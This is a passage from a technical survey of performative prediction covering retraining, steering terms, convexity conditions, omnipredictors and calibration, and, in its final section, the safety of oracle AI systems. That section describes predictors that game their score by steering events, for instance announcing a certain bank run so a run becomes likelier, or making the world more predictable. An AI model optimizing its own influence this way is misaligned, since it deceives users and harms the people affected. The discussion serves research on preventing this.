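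A shop that keeps raising its margin in small steps for this reason ends up at $50, where it sells nothing. That margin is stable because when nothing sells, every margin earns the same amount, zero. The optimal margin is $25, which sells 50 units and earns $1,250. Izzo and colleagues give an example with the same algebra, in which the stable model is also twice the optimal one.

How much a learner can gain by anticipating the response to its model depends on its influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner measure this influence by performative power, the most that a firm can change its users' data, on average, by changing its model. If a learner fits the data it has now, its performative risk exceeds the lowest possible by at most a constant times its performative power. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a firm without performative power to a price taker in economics, which has to accept market conditions,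 and one that has it to a price maker.

### The steering term

Calculus shows what retraining leaves out. Let p_θ(z) be the probability (or probability density) of the data point z once the learner has deployed θ. The performative risk is then

PR(θ) = ∫ ℓ(z; θ) p_θ(z) dz.

Since θ appears in both factors, the product rule gives two terms:

∇PR(θ) = ∫ ∇ℓ(z; θ) p_θ(z) dz + ∫ ℓ(z; θ) ∇p_θ(z) dz.

The gradient of a logarithm is ∇log p = ∇p/p, so ∇p_θ can be replaced by p_θ ∇log p_θ. Both integrals then become averages over the data that θ brings about:

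∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p_θ(z)].

The average E[∇ℓ], the fitting term, is the ordinary gradient of machine learning. It measures how a change in the model would alter the loss if the data stayed as they are. The average E[ℓ ∇log p_θ], the steering term, measures how the same change would alter the loss by moving the data. The name follows Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who distinguish learning, or fitting current conditions well, from steering the data toward a distribution with lower loss.

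∇log p_θ(z) is the proportional rate at which z becomes more common as θ increases. These rates average to zero because the probabilities always add up to one, so some data can become more common only if other data become rarer. The steering term is therefore negative when increasing θ replaces high-loss data with low-loss data.

Retraining uses only the fitting term. *The Decoupled Risk Landscape in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2025) points out that this term is zero at a stable model, while at an optimal model the two terms add up to zero. (Both statements assume the model is not at the edge of the permitted range.) So unless the steering term is also zero at a stable model, the learner can lower its performative risk by changing the model slightly. At an optimal model, a worse fit would cancel any further gain from steering.

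In the coin example, the fitting term is the average of −2X(Y − ½ − θX), which comes to

−2(μ + εθ) + 2θ.

For the steering term, take X = +1. Raising θ by a small amount raises the chance of heads by ε times that amount and lowers the chance of tails equally. The loss is (½ − θ)² on heads and (½ + θ)² on tails, so heads cost 2θ less. The steering term is therefore −2εθ, and X = −1 gives the same result. The two terms add up to −2μ + 2(1 − 2ε)θ, which is the slope of the parabola found earlier. With μ = ε = 0.2 they have these values:

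| Model | θ | Fitting term | Steering term | Slope of performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before any deployment | 0.2 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.16 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.133 | −0.133 | 0 |

Retraining stops at θ = 0.25 because the fitting term is zero there. The steering term still favours a larger θ, and it outweighs the worsening fit until θ reaches one third.

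Miller and colleagues draw a practical conclusion from this for learners who care about more than accuracy. A lender that wants a model to predict defaults well and also keep the default rate low might add a penalty to the loss for each default. Once the data are fixed, that penalty is the same for every model, so it affects the steering term but not the fitting term. Retraining therefore has the same stable models with or without it.

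In the rainy-day travel example, the trip takes 55 − θ/2 minutes when the forecast is θ, so the stable forecast is 36⅔ minutes, which is exactly right. It is also optimal if the loss is squared error alone. Now suppose the learner wants shorter trips and adds a penalty of 9 per minute of travel. The stable forecast remains 36⅔, but the optimal forecast rises to 37⅔. This forecast overstates the trip by 1½ minutes, and the trip becomes half a minute shorter because more drivers stay home.

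### Why a convex loss is not enough

A learner that knows both terms may still not find the optimal model by gradient descent, because performative risk can be non-convex even when the loss is a convex function of the parameters for every data point. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, but a non-convex function can have other local minima where descent stops.

The performative risk, DPR(θ, θ), can curve downward even when DPR is convex in each argument with the other held fixed, because changing θ changes both the deployed model and the scored model. For example, the product −θφ is a straight line in each variable when the other is fixed, but setting φ = θ gives −θ², which curves downward everywhere.

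Miller and colleagues found conditions that rule this out. The new one, mixture dominance, concerns how the data change. Take two models, θ and θ′, and a weighted average of their parameters, αθ + (1 − α)θ′. The learner could deploy this averaged model. Alternatively, it could collect data under θ and under θ′ separately and pool them in the proportions α and 1 − α. Mixture dominance holds if every fixed model φ has at least as high a loss on the pooled data as on the data from the averaged model:

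DPR(αθ + (1 − α)θ′, φ) ≤ α DPR(θ, φ) + (1 − α) DPR(θ′, φ),

for all θ, θ′ and φ and every α between 0 and 1. In other words, DPR is convex in the deployed model. The biased coin satisfies the condition with equality, because its chance of heads is a linear function of θ.

The condition can fail when the response is slightly curved. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, consider a coin whose chance of heads is ½ + μθ + ηθ² when the forecast of heads is θ. A fixed forecast φ then has an expected squared error of

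φ² + (1 − 2φ)(½ + μθ + ηθ²).

If φ is above ½, the factor 1 − 2φ is negative, so for any positive η the loss curves downward in θ and mixture dominance fails.

The theorem of Miller and colleagues combines mixture dominance with the conditions on ε, β and γ from the retraining theorem. If all of them hold, the performative risk is (γ − 2εβ)-convex. This means that it satisfies

PR(θ′) ≥ PR(θ) + ∇PR(θ)·(θ′ − θ) + ((γ − 2εβ)/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

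If γ − 2εβ is positive, the risk curves upward everywhere. If it is negative, the risk may curve downward, but by no more than 2εβ − γ.

The proof splits the change in risk from θ to θ′ into two parts:

PR(θ′) − PR(θ) = [DPR(θ′, θ′) − DPR(θ′, θ)] + [DPR(θ′, θ) − DPR(θ, θ)].

In the right-hand bracket, the scored model stays at θ and only the data change. By mixture dominance, this bracket is at least the steering term at θ times (θ′ − θ). In the left-hand bracket, the data stay at D(θ′) and only the scored model changes. By strong convexity, this bracket is at least the average slope of the loss times (θ′ − θ), plus (γ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

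That average slope is measured on D(θ′), but the fitting term at θ uses D(θ). As in the retraining theorem, the two slopes differ by at most εβ‖θ′ − θ‖. Swapping them therefore subtracts at most εβ‖θ′ − θ‖² from the bound, which leaves (γ/2 − εβ)‖θ′ − θ‖² and proves the result.

The risk is therefore guaranteed to be convex when ε is at most γ/(2β), or equivalently when ρ is at most ½. This is half the limit for retraining, and the coin example shows why. When θ rises by one unit, the fitting term rises by 2(1 − ε), which is positive as long as ε is below 1. The steering term falls by 2ε, so the slope of the full risk rises by only 2 − 4ε, which is positive only when ε is below ½. The theorem's bound is exact here, since γ − 2εβ also equals 2 − 4ε.

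Mixture dominance alone cannot raise this limit. Miller and colleagues constructed a problem that satisfies all the conditions and stops being convex exactly at ρ = ½. When ρ is between ½ and 1, retraining on this problem converges to the worst model.

### Strong responses that leave the risk convex

The limit of ½ is a worst case, and some populations can respond much more strongly without making the risk non-convex. The main examples are location-scale families, in which the model shifts or stretches a fixed set of data by amounts that are linear in its parameters:

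z = (Σ₀ + Σ(θ))z₀ + μ₀ + μθ.

Here z₀ is a data point drawn from a fixed distribution with mean zero. The term μθ shifts it, and Σ(θ) stretches it. The credit-scoring simulation uses only the shift.

A location-scale family satisfies mixture dominance whenever the loss is also convex in the data. Suppose deploying θ raises everyone's value by 2, deploying θ′ lowers it by 2, and deploying their average leaves it unchanged. Pooling the data from θ and θ′ gives the same mean as deploying the averaged model, but the pooled values are more spread out, so a convex loss is higher on them on average.

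Miller and colleagues proved a stronger theorem for these families. If the loss is γ_z-strongly convex in the data, the performative risk is at least (γ − β²/γ_z)-convex, regardless of ε. For half the squared error, ½(z − θ)², all three constants are 1, so the bound is zero and the risk is convex however strong the response.

Their election example shows why. A forecaster predicts the final margin between two candidates as x·θ, where x contains features such as past polling averages. A forecast of a large margin may discourage people from voting, so the actual margin also depends on the model:

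y = g(x) + μ·θ + ξ.

The function g can be anything, μ measures the response, and ξ is random noise with mean zero. The forecast error is

y − x·θ = g(x) + ξ + (μ − x)·θ,

which is linear in θ. Squaring a linear function gives a convex one, and so does taking its absolute value. The performative risk is therefore convex for any g and any μ, although the sensitivity is the length of μ and can be as large as one likes.

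For instance, suppose that a candidate would win by 10 points without a forecast, and that each point of forecast lead reduces the actual margin by 1.5 points because some supporters stay home. Starting from a forecast of 10, repeated refitting gives −5, then 17.5, then −16.25, and the forecasts swing ever more widely. Apart from the noise, the performative risk of a forecast θ is (10 − 2.5θ)², which is smallest at θ = 4. A forecast of 4 points is therefore both stable and optimal, but retraining from any other starting point moves away from it.

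Miller and colleagues simulated a linear regression of this kind. With a sensitivity of 0.01, methods that converge to stable models came close to the lowest performative risk. With a sensitivity of 100, those methods made no progress, while methods that minimize the performative risk directly still reduced it.

The direction of the response can matter more than its strength. Cyffers, Atif and colleagues point out in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) that the shop's pricing problem is convex no matter how steeply demand falls as the price rises. If demand rose even slightly with the price, the problem would no longer be convex.

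They proved a similar result for a classifier that favours people with high scores x·θ. The people who belong in the unfavoured class shift their features by Πθ, where Π is a matrix, and everyone else's features stay the same. This adds θ·Πθ to the scores of those who shift. If that amount is never negative, the shift makes the two classes harder to tell apart, and the performative risk is convex however strong the shift is, for several common losses, including the logistic loss.

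These results cover linear models and linear responses, assumptions that Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues consider unrealistic for many applications. They plotted the performative risk of a small neural network on the credit data used in earlier simulations, and the curve was clearly not convex. A learner using such a model could follow the full gradient and still fail to reach the optimum.

### Whether a learner can know that it has found the optimum

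Critics of this approach object that optimality, unlike stability, is hard to certify. Kehrenberg and colleagues also make this point. For example, the steering term depends on how the data would change, which one deployment doesn't reveal.

Suppose a learner deploys θ = 0.25 in the coin example and sees heads 75 percent of the time at X = +1. This happens if μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, in which case the optimal model is θ = 1/3. It also happens if μ = 0.25 and the forecast does not affect the coin (ε = 0), in which case θ = 0.25 is already optimal. The learner cannot distinguish these cases by observing more tosses under this model alone.

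Supporters reply that a learner can get close to the optimum if it knows something about the form of the response. If it knows that the chance of heads is linear in θ, a second deployment is enough. Heads come up 74 percent of the time at θ = 0.2 and 75 percent at θ = 0.25, so ε is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 and μ is 0.2. The learner can then calculate the optimal value, one third, without deploying it. For location families, Miller and colleagues similarly deploy varied models, estimate the shift and minimize the risk that the estimate implies. The learner may not need to experiment if it already knows the response and the response is linear. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) gives an unbiased estimate of performative risk for such a case, using only data from before deployment.

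The assumed form will usually be somewhat wrong. Lin and Zrnic showed that the resulting model's risk exceeds the optimum's by at most twice the sum of two errors. The first is the largest gap between the true risk and the risk under the best-fitting response of the assumed form. The second comes from limited data and shrinks as the learner collects more.

The curved coin example illustrates this. Let μ = 0.2 and η = 0.1, and suppose the learner wrongly assumes a straight-line response, ½ + bθ. After many deployments spread evenly between 0 and 1, it estimates b as 0.275 and calculates an optimal forecast of about 0.81, while the true optimum is 1.

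| Forecast | θ | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.683 | 0.216 |
| Optimal under the assumed straight line | 0.806 | 0.205 |
| Truly optimal | 1 | 0.200 |

Even with the wrong assumption, the learner closes about two thirds of the gap between the stable model's risk and the lowest possible risk. The remaining excess is about 0.005, below the bound of 0.05. A model can have low risk even if its parameters are far from the optimal ones, but *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) also bounds the distance between the learned and optimal parameters when the true or assumed risk function is strongly convex. That distance falls to zero if the assumed family contains the true response and the learner has enough data.

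These guarantees depend on how wrong the assumed response is across all the models the learner might choose, but the learner can measure this error only for models it has deployed. It can deploy the model it has calculated and check whether the data match its expectations. If they don't, the assumption is wrong. Even if they do, a model the learner has never tried could still be better.

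## The case for calibrated predictions of outcomes

A learner that minimizes performative risk needs a loss chosen before training, and that single loss has to account for both the accuracy of the forecasts and their effects. Some researchers prefer to separate the two. They think a predictor should be right about what happens after people act on its predictions, and that how to act is a separate decision. A school board or a bank can then revisit that decision whenever its aims change, without training a new model.

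Kim and Perdomo develop this view with the example of school districts that help pupils whom a model rates as unlikely to graduate. If the help works, those pupils graduate and the ratings look wrong. So a district that judged its system by accuracy alone would have a reason to withhold the help.

### One predictor for many losses

Outcome performativity formalizes this situation. Each person has features x, and forecasts cannot change the distribution of these features. The learner chooses ŷ from a finite set of options, which may be forecasts, ratings or actions. The outcome y is 1 with probability p\*(x, ŷ) and 0 otherwise.

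A pupil's past test scores fit this description, because a rating given today cannot alter them. Strategic classification does not fit, because people change x. Traffic forecasts given to each driver separately do not fit either, because a trip also depends on the forecasts other drivers received. Within these limits, p\* can be any function, including a discontinuous one.

Suppose that a rating of "at risk" brings tutoring and a rating of "on track" does not. The best decision for each of three pupils depends on what the district wants:

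| Pupil | Chance of graduating without tutoring | Chance with tutoring | To have the most graduates | The same, if tutoring costs 0.1 of a graduate | To have the fewest wrong ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 35% | Tutor | Tutor | Tutor |
| B | 50% | 80% | Tutor | Tutor | Don't tutor |
| C | 90% | 92% | Tutor | Don't tutor | Don't tutor |

The district that wants accurate ratings leaves out pupil B, whom tutoring would help most. All three decisions follow from the same two columns of probabilities, so a district with those columns could change its aims without collecting new data.

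Kim and Perdomo's performative omnipredictor is a function p̃(x, ŷ) that estimates these columns. For a loss ℓ, the district computes each option's expected loss as if p̃ were true and chooses the option with the lowest. This gives a decision rule f̃. The function p̃ is an omnipredictor for a set of losses L and a set of competing rules H if, for every loss in L, the performative risk of f̃ is at most slightly higher than that of the best rule in H.

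The true function p\* would qualify, but it may be too complicated to learn, and a simple approximation can fail completely. In Kim and Perdomo's example, x and the decision ŷ are each +1 or −1, and y = 1 has probability ½ + βxŷ. With β = 0.3, the probability that y = 1 is 80 percent when the decision matches x and 20 percent when it does not. If the learner assigns decisions at random, y has no correlation with x alone or with ŷ alone. A logistic regression on x and ŷ therefore estimates 50 percent in every case, which does not help the learner choose a decision under any loss.

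### Tests that the predictor has to pass

Kim and Perdomo's solution adapts outcome indistinguishability, an idea from ordinary supervised learning. The learner requires only that outcomes simulated from p̃ pass a fixed list of tests against real outcomes, not that p̃ match p\* everywhere. Each test takes one loss and one decision rule, and checks that the rule's average loss on simulated outcomes is within ε of its average loss on real ones (ε here is a tolerance, not the sensitivity of the distribution map). The list covers every rule in H and the rules f̃ chosen using p̃.

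The constant estimate of 50 percent fails such a test because the rule "match the decision to x" succeeds 80 percent of the time in reality but 50 percent in the simulation.

Passing all the tests is enough to make p̃ an omnipredictor. Write Real(h) for the average loss of a rule h on real outcomes and Sim(h) for its average loss on simulated ones. Then for every rule h in H,

Real(f̃) ≤ Sim(f̃) + ε ≤ Sim(h) + ε ≤ Real(h) + 2ε.

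The first and last steps hold because p̃ has passed a test of each. The middle step holds because f̃ is by construction the best rule in the simulation.

To find such a p̃, the learner starts by setting every estimate to 50 percent. It then looks for a test that fails, shifts the estimates involved in that test, and repeats. If losses lie between 0 and 1, every correction reduces the squared distance between p̃ and p\* by at least ε². With k options, the squared distance starts at k or less, so the learner makes at most k/ε² corrections. For two options and a tolerance of ε = 0.05, the limit is 800 corrections, regardless of how complicated p\* is.

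### What the guarantee costs

The tests need real outcomes under decisions the district might not normally take, so Kim and Perdomo assume a randomized trial in which each pupil gets one of the k options at random. Any rule agrees with the random choice for about one pupil in k, and those pupils' outcomes show how the rule would have worked for everyone. A single trial can therefore evaluate every rule in H. The options need not be equally likely, as long as the learner knows the probabilities and every pupil has some chance of getting each option.

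For losses between 0 and 1, a trial of

n = 2k² ln(2|H||L|/δ)/ε²

pupils is enough to estimate every loss of every rule in H to within ε, with probability 1 − δ. With two options, ten losses, a million rules, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95 percent confidence, this comes to about 63,000 pupils. Doubling the number of rules adds only about 2,200.

Testing the rules that p̃ recommends requires much more data, because those rules can change after every correction. In Kim and Perdomo's simplest procedure, the learner collects fresh random data each time, and the total grows in proportion to k³/ε⁴, up to a logarithmic factor. In the same example, that is more than 11 million pupils before including constant factors. Kim and Perdomo did not try to find the tightest bound, so a better analysis may lower the figure. A district would still have to deny help at random to some pupils who need it.

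In return, the learner does not have to assume a particular form for the response. Kim and Perdomo also show how to keep the guarantee when the mix of pupils changes for outside reasons, such as a new district joining. The learner adds tests that weight some pupils more than others, and needs more data if the new mix contains many pupils of a kind that was rare in the trial.

### Calibration against the outcomes a forecast causes

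An omnipredictor gives one estimate for each option, but a pupil or a teacher may want a single number that already takes the school's response into account. The usual requirement is calibration, which means that 70 percent of the pupils with a 70 percent forecast should graduate. Multicalibration requires the same within each group on a given list. Under outcome performativity, both requirements apply to the outcomes that occur after the school has acted on the forecast.

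Suppose two schools of equal size, North and South, tutor every pupil whose forecast chance of graduating is below 75 percent. At North, 70 percent of pupils graduate without tutoring and 80 percent with it. At South, the figures are 50 and 60 percent.

| Attempt | School | Forecast | Tutoring | Pupils who graduate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast for everyone | North | 70% | Yes | 80% |
| | South | 70% | Yes | 60% |
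| Corrected for each school | North | 80% | No | 70% |
| | South | 60% | Yes | 60% |

The first attempt is calibrated because 70 percent of all pupils graduate, but it is not multicalibrated because it is wrong at each school. Correcting each school's forecast would solve the problem if forecasts didn't affect graduation rates. Here the correction works at South but not at North, where raising the forecast ends the tutoring that had kept the graduation rate high.

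Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, states the requirement as a set of tests. A forecast p is performatively multicalibrated to within ε if

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every test c in a chosen set C,

where y is the outcome that follows the forecast. The test c = 1 checks only the overall average, and the first attempt passes it with an error of zero. A test that equals 1 at North and 0 at South gives an error of 0.05, because half the pupils attend North and their forecast is 10 points too low. The more tests C contains, the closer p must come to the true chance for each pupil.

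### The 1954 arguments that a public forecast can be correct

No single forecast is right for North, so a correct public forecast does not always exist. Economists since Morgenstern had worried that if a forecaster adjusted a forecast to allow for people's reaction, people would react to the new forecast too, and the corrections might never end. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls the same year, addressed this worry with a fixed-point theorem.

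Let R(P) be the result of an election, as a share of the vote, after a pollster publishes the forecast P. The forecast is correct if R(P) = P. Since shares lie between 0 and 1, R(P) − P cannot be negative at P = 0 or positive at P = 1. If R is continuous, the difference must therefore be zero for some P between 0 and 1, and that forecast is correct. At North, R is not continuous. It drops from 80 to 70 percent when the forecast reaches 75, so R(P) never equals P.

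The theorem holds even when repeated corrections do not converge. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), a reply to the philosopher Roger Buck, Grunberg and Modigliani called it a tempting mistake to think the theorem requires convergence. For example, a correct forecast exists for the candidate whose supporters stay home when the forecast looks good, even though retraining moves predictions away from it.

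But a proof that a correct forecast exists does not show how to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster would have to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. Existence is also less certain in richer models. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) showed that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

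### Forecasting by correcting past errors

Perdomo's 2025 result gives a way to find such forecasts without knowing R, even when R jumps. It builds on defensive forecasting, a method due to Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in which each forecast makes up for earlier errors. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, explain the simplest version. Let S be the sum of all past errors y − p. If S is positive, past forecasts were too low in total, and the learner forecasts 1. Otherwise it forecasts 0. After the next error e, the squared total is

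(S + e)² = S² + 2Se + e².

A forecast of 1 cannot be too low and a forecast of 0 cannot be too high, so Se is never positive. The squared total therefore grows by at most 1 per round, and after T rounds the average error is at most 1/√T. This bound holds even if an opponent chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast, so it also holds when a population reacts to forecasts, which is usually a milder case.

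To pass finer tests, the learner gives more weight to past errors in cases that resemble the current one. Resemblance includes having a similar forecast, so the weighted sum of errors, S(p), depends on the forecast p the learner is considering. If S(1) is at least 0, the learner forecasts 1. Otherwise, if S(0) is at most 0, it forecasts 0. If neither holds, S(p) changes sign between 0 and 1, and the learner chooses a p at which S(p) is zero. Such a p is guaranteed to exist if S is continuous, which the learner can ensure because it chooses the weights. The 1954 proofs needed continuity in how people respond, but this method needs it only in the learner's own tests.

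Perdomo turns the sequence of forecasts into a predictor for new people. The learner runs the method on n people one after another and keeps all n forecasting functions. For each new person, it picks one of these functions at random. If C consists of N continuous tests with values between −1 and 1, then with probability 1 − δ every test error is at most

√(N/n) + 4√((ln N + ln(1/δ))/n).

For 100 tests and 95 percent confidence, the bound is about 0.21 after 10,000 people and 0.02 after a million. The learner also needs each outcome before it makes the next forecast, which is difficult for a school that waits years to find out who graduates.

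The random choice makes a forecast possible for North. If half its pupils get a forecast of 74.9 percent and half get 75 percent, the first half receive tutoring and 80 percent of them graduate, compared with 70 percent of the second half. Forecasts and outcomes both average about 75 percent. A continuous test treats the two forecasts almost alike, so the errors cancel. But sorting the pupils by their exact forecast would show that both forecasts are wrong by about five points. Perdomo's guarantee covers only tests that are continuous in the forecast, so it does not rule out these errors.

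### From calibration to stability

Perdomo also proved that a multicalibrated forecast is performatively stable when outcomes are binary and the loss is squared error. Compare the forecast p with any competing model h on the data that p brings about. Writing y − h as (y − p) + (p − h) and squaring gives

E(y − h)² − E(y − p)² = E(p − h)² + 2E[(p − h)(y − p)].

The first term on the right cannot be negative. In the second, p − h equals (p − ½) − (h − ½), so if p passes the tests c = p − ½ and c = h(x) − ½ to within ε, the second term is at least −4ε. Therefore, no competing model that the tests cover can beat p by more than 4ε on these data.

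Unlike the retraining theorem, Perdomo's result does not require a smooth or weak response, so it also applies to schools that help everyone below a cut-off. But it assumes that features stay fixed, and the stable predictor is usually a random choice among many functions rather than a single model. Farina and Perdomo later used stable mixtures to remove the assumption about features.

### Calibrated forecasts with bad results

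A forecast can be calibrated without being useful, and Perdomo gives an example in which a calibrated forecast has nearly the worst possible accuracy. There are no features, and the chance that y = 1 is p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most ½, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. As at North, no single forecast is correct, but a random choice between ½ and a number just above it passes every continuous test. Its squared error is about 0.25, the same as forecasting ½ for a fair coin. If the learner forecast 0 instead, y would equal 1 only 1 percent of the time and the squared error would be 0.01.

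Every forecast from 0 to 1 is wrong by exactly 0.01. If calibration allowed an error of one percentage point, all of them would count as calibrated, and calibration could not distinguish the best forecast from the worst.

A correct forecast can also bring about an outcome that nobody wants. Palacio-Vera considers people who do what they expect others to do, such as depositors during a bank run. If they all believe a forecast of a run, they withdraw their money and the run happens, whereas if they all believe a forecast of calm, they leave their money in the bank. Both forecasts would be correct, so calibration gives no reason to prefer the forecast of calm.

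Perdomo accepts that correcting past errors leads to stability, not optimality, and that getting good results also requires considering how forecasts affect outcomes. An omnipredictor contains that information because it estimates the outcome of every option. In Perdomo's example, it would show that the event almost never follows a forecast of 0 and almost always follows a forecast of 1. Either forecast would work if the goal is accuracy, but 1 is the better choice if the goal is for the event to happen.

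An omnipredictor's estimates do not have to be fully calibrated. For full calibration, the learner would have to check every combination of estimates separately, and with five options and estimates rounded to ten levels, there are 100,000 combinations. Kim and Perdomo therefore require only that the estimates be right on average among the people to whom a given rule assigns a given option. This is enough to make good decisions, but a pupil who reads an estimate of 80 percent cannot be sure that it is right for similar pupils.

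Separating prediction from decision also doesn't remove the conflict when the decision is a public forecast. If the learner in the coin example used an omnipredictor with squared error, it would have an accurate estimate that heads come up 76.7 percent of the time after a forecast of 83.3 percent, but it would still announce 83.3 percent. It could publish the more accurate estimate alongside the forecast, but people might then respond to both numbers, and p\*(x, ŷ) doesn't account for the second number's effect on the outcome.

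## The safety case for predictors that do not optimize their own influence

An oracle AI answers questions and takes no other action. AI safety researchers have proposed oracles as a safer way to use very capable systems, because they could be useful without pursuing goals in the world. But people act on an oracle's answers, so it still affects events. If training rewards an oracle for accuracy, it can raise its score by predicting events better or by making them easier to predict. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that a system that maximizes the long-term accuracy of its predictions might make the world more predictable. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) cites as the worst case that dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

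The biased coin is a mild version of this problem, because overstating the forecast makes the coin more predictable. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) works out how general the problem is and argues that stable predictors avoid part of it.

### Reports, beliefs and scores

This model has no features or parameters, only a forecast. The system reports p, which gives a probability for each possible outcome. Its belief f(p) consists of the probabilities it considers correct after reporting p. The system knows f, but its users do not. If the beliefs are right, f plays the same role as the distribution map.

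A scoring rule S scores a report of probabilities once the outcome is known. S(p, q) is the expected score of the report p when the outcomes have probabilities q. The rule is strictly proper if, for every q, reporting p = q gives a higher expected score than any other report. Two examples are the negative squared error and the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to the actual outcome.

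An optimal report maximizes S(p, f(p)). A stable report p\* maximizes S(p, f(p\*)) over all p, with f(p\*) held fixed. A fixed point is a report with f(p) = p, so it still matches the system's beliefs after the report is made.

In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is then

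f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Reports of 10, 60 and 90 percent are fixed points, but none of them is optimal under squared error:

| Report | Chance of a run after the report | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% (optimal) | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain. This overstates the probability of a run by 5.4 percentage points, but the announcement also makes a run more likely and therefore easier to predict. Under the log score, a report of 100 percent receives an infinite penalty if no run happens, so the optimal report is about 97 percent, and a run follows about 94 percent of the time.

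### Why optimal reports are inaccurate

The general argument uses a standard way of writing strictly proper rules. With two outcomes, p and q are single probabilities, and

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where G is a strictly convex function and g is its slope. Setting q = p shows that G(p) is the expected score of an accurate report. Since G curves upward, its highest value is at 0 or 1, so the accurate reports with the best scores are extreme ones.

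The slope of the score that the system achieves is

d/dp S(p, f(p)) = g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p).

These are the fitting term and the steering term again, with their signs reversed because a higher score is better. At a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, the fitting term is zero, so the report can be optimal only if the steering term is zero too. That happens only if a small change in the report has no effect on the outcome (f′ = 0) or the report is at the lowest point of G (g = 0), which for squared error is 50 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if f is a random smooth function from a broad class, the probability that either condition holds at such a fixed point is zero. Optimal reports are then almost never fixed points, except possibly at 0 or 1.

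Even when there is only one fixed point, a different report can score higher. This can happen for any strictly proper scoring rule and any p\* between 0 and 1 if the response is f(p) = (1 − α)p + αp\*. When α = 0, every report is a fixed point, and some report more extreme than p\* scores higher than p\*. When α is positive but small enough, p\* is the only fixed point, but the more extreme report is still accurate enough to score higher.

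Setting the slope to zero also shows how large the error is:

p − f(p) = f′(p)g(p)/g′(p).

For squared error, g(p)/g′(p) is p − ½, so the exaggeration equals the strength of the response times the distance of the report from 50 percent. In the coin example this is 0.2 × 33.3, or 6.7 points, as found earlier. For any number of outcomes, the error satisfies

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ L_f·L_G/γ.

Here L_f is the most that beliefs can move per unit change in the report (similar to the sensitivity ε), L_G is the steepest slope of G, and γ is the strong convexity of G. With two outcomes and squared error, the optimal report can be off by at most L_f/2. If each extra point in the forecast moves the true chance by a quarter of a point, the maximum error is 12.5 percentage points. For the log score, the slope g of G has no upper limit, but g/g′ never exceeds about 0.22, so the maximum error in the same case is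 about 5.6 points.

When there are only two outcomes, a different scoring rule can shrink the error further. With g(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio g/g′ is 1/K, which the designer can make as small as they like by raising K, but the stakes become extremely uneven. To keep the error below one percentage point when L_f is ½, K has to be 50, and the rule penalizes a small error near 67 percent about 4,000 times as heavily as the same error near 50 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength.

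Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with squared error. With two outcomes and a linear response, the largest error matched the bound as long as L_f was at most ½. They then drew 1,000 random linear responses with five outcomes and found the optimal report for 948 of them (the other runs took more than two minutes). The mean error was 0.100 and the median 0.076, and a quarter of the errors were above 0.138. Moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another produces an error of about 0.1. They conclude that errors above 5 to 10 percent are common in this setting.

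The simulated responses were strong, however. L_f averaged about 0.56, so the bound averaged about 0.5, five times the mean error. Most public forecasts probably have much less influence than that, and the bound shrinks in proportion to L_f.

### Stable reports, stop-gradients and the oracle game

Stable reports do not have this inaccuracy. Treutlein and Hudson, two of the paper's authors, give a short proof that under a strictly proper rule the stable reports are exactly the fixed points:

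- If f(p\*) = p\*, then S(p, f(p\*)) = S(p, p\*), which is highest at p = p\*, so p\* is stable.
- If p\* is stable, it maximizes S(p, f(p\*)), which is highest only at p = f(p\*), so p\* = f(p\*).

The proof assumes that the system can report any probabilities. A stable linear model, for example, may be inaccurate if no linear model can represent the true probabilities.

The stop-gradient operation in standard machine learning libraries implements "held fixed" by using a quantity's value but treating its derivative as zero. Applying it to f(p) removes the steering term and leaves g′(p)(f(p) − p). As long as g′ is positive, this expression is zero only at a fixed point.

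Treutlein and Hudson suggest that a system might also learn to reason this way without any such instruction, through training on historical data. The system would learn to match its reports to its beliefs, and it would never gain from considering its influence because it has none on past events. But a system that did consider its influence would score equally well on those data, so training would not favor either one. Hudson lists this as one way that steering could appear without anyone training for it, since a model that has seen only historical data may start to optimize its influence once it is in use and has information that its predictions affect outcomes.

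Treutlein and Hudson describe the reasoning behind a stop-gradient as an oracle game between two players, who might be two parts of the same system. The predictor chooses p and receives S(p, q). The world model chooses q and receives −½(f(p) − q)², so its best choice is q = f(p). The predictor's best response to any q is p = q. In a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its choice alone, both conditions hold, so p = f(p). This result depends on the players choosing simultaneously. If the predictor chose first and anticipated the world model's answer, it would maximize S(p, f(p)) and make the optimal report.

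### Which training methods lead to which reports

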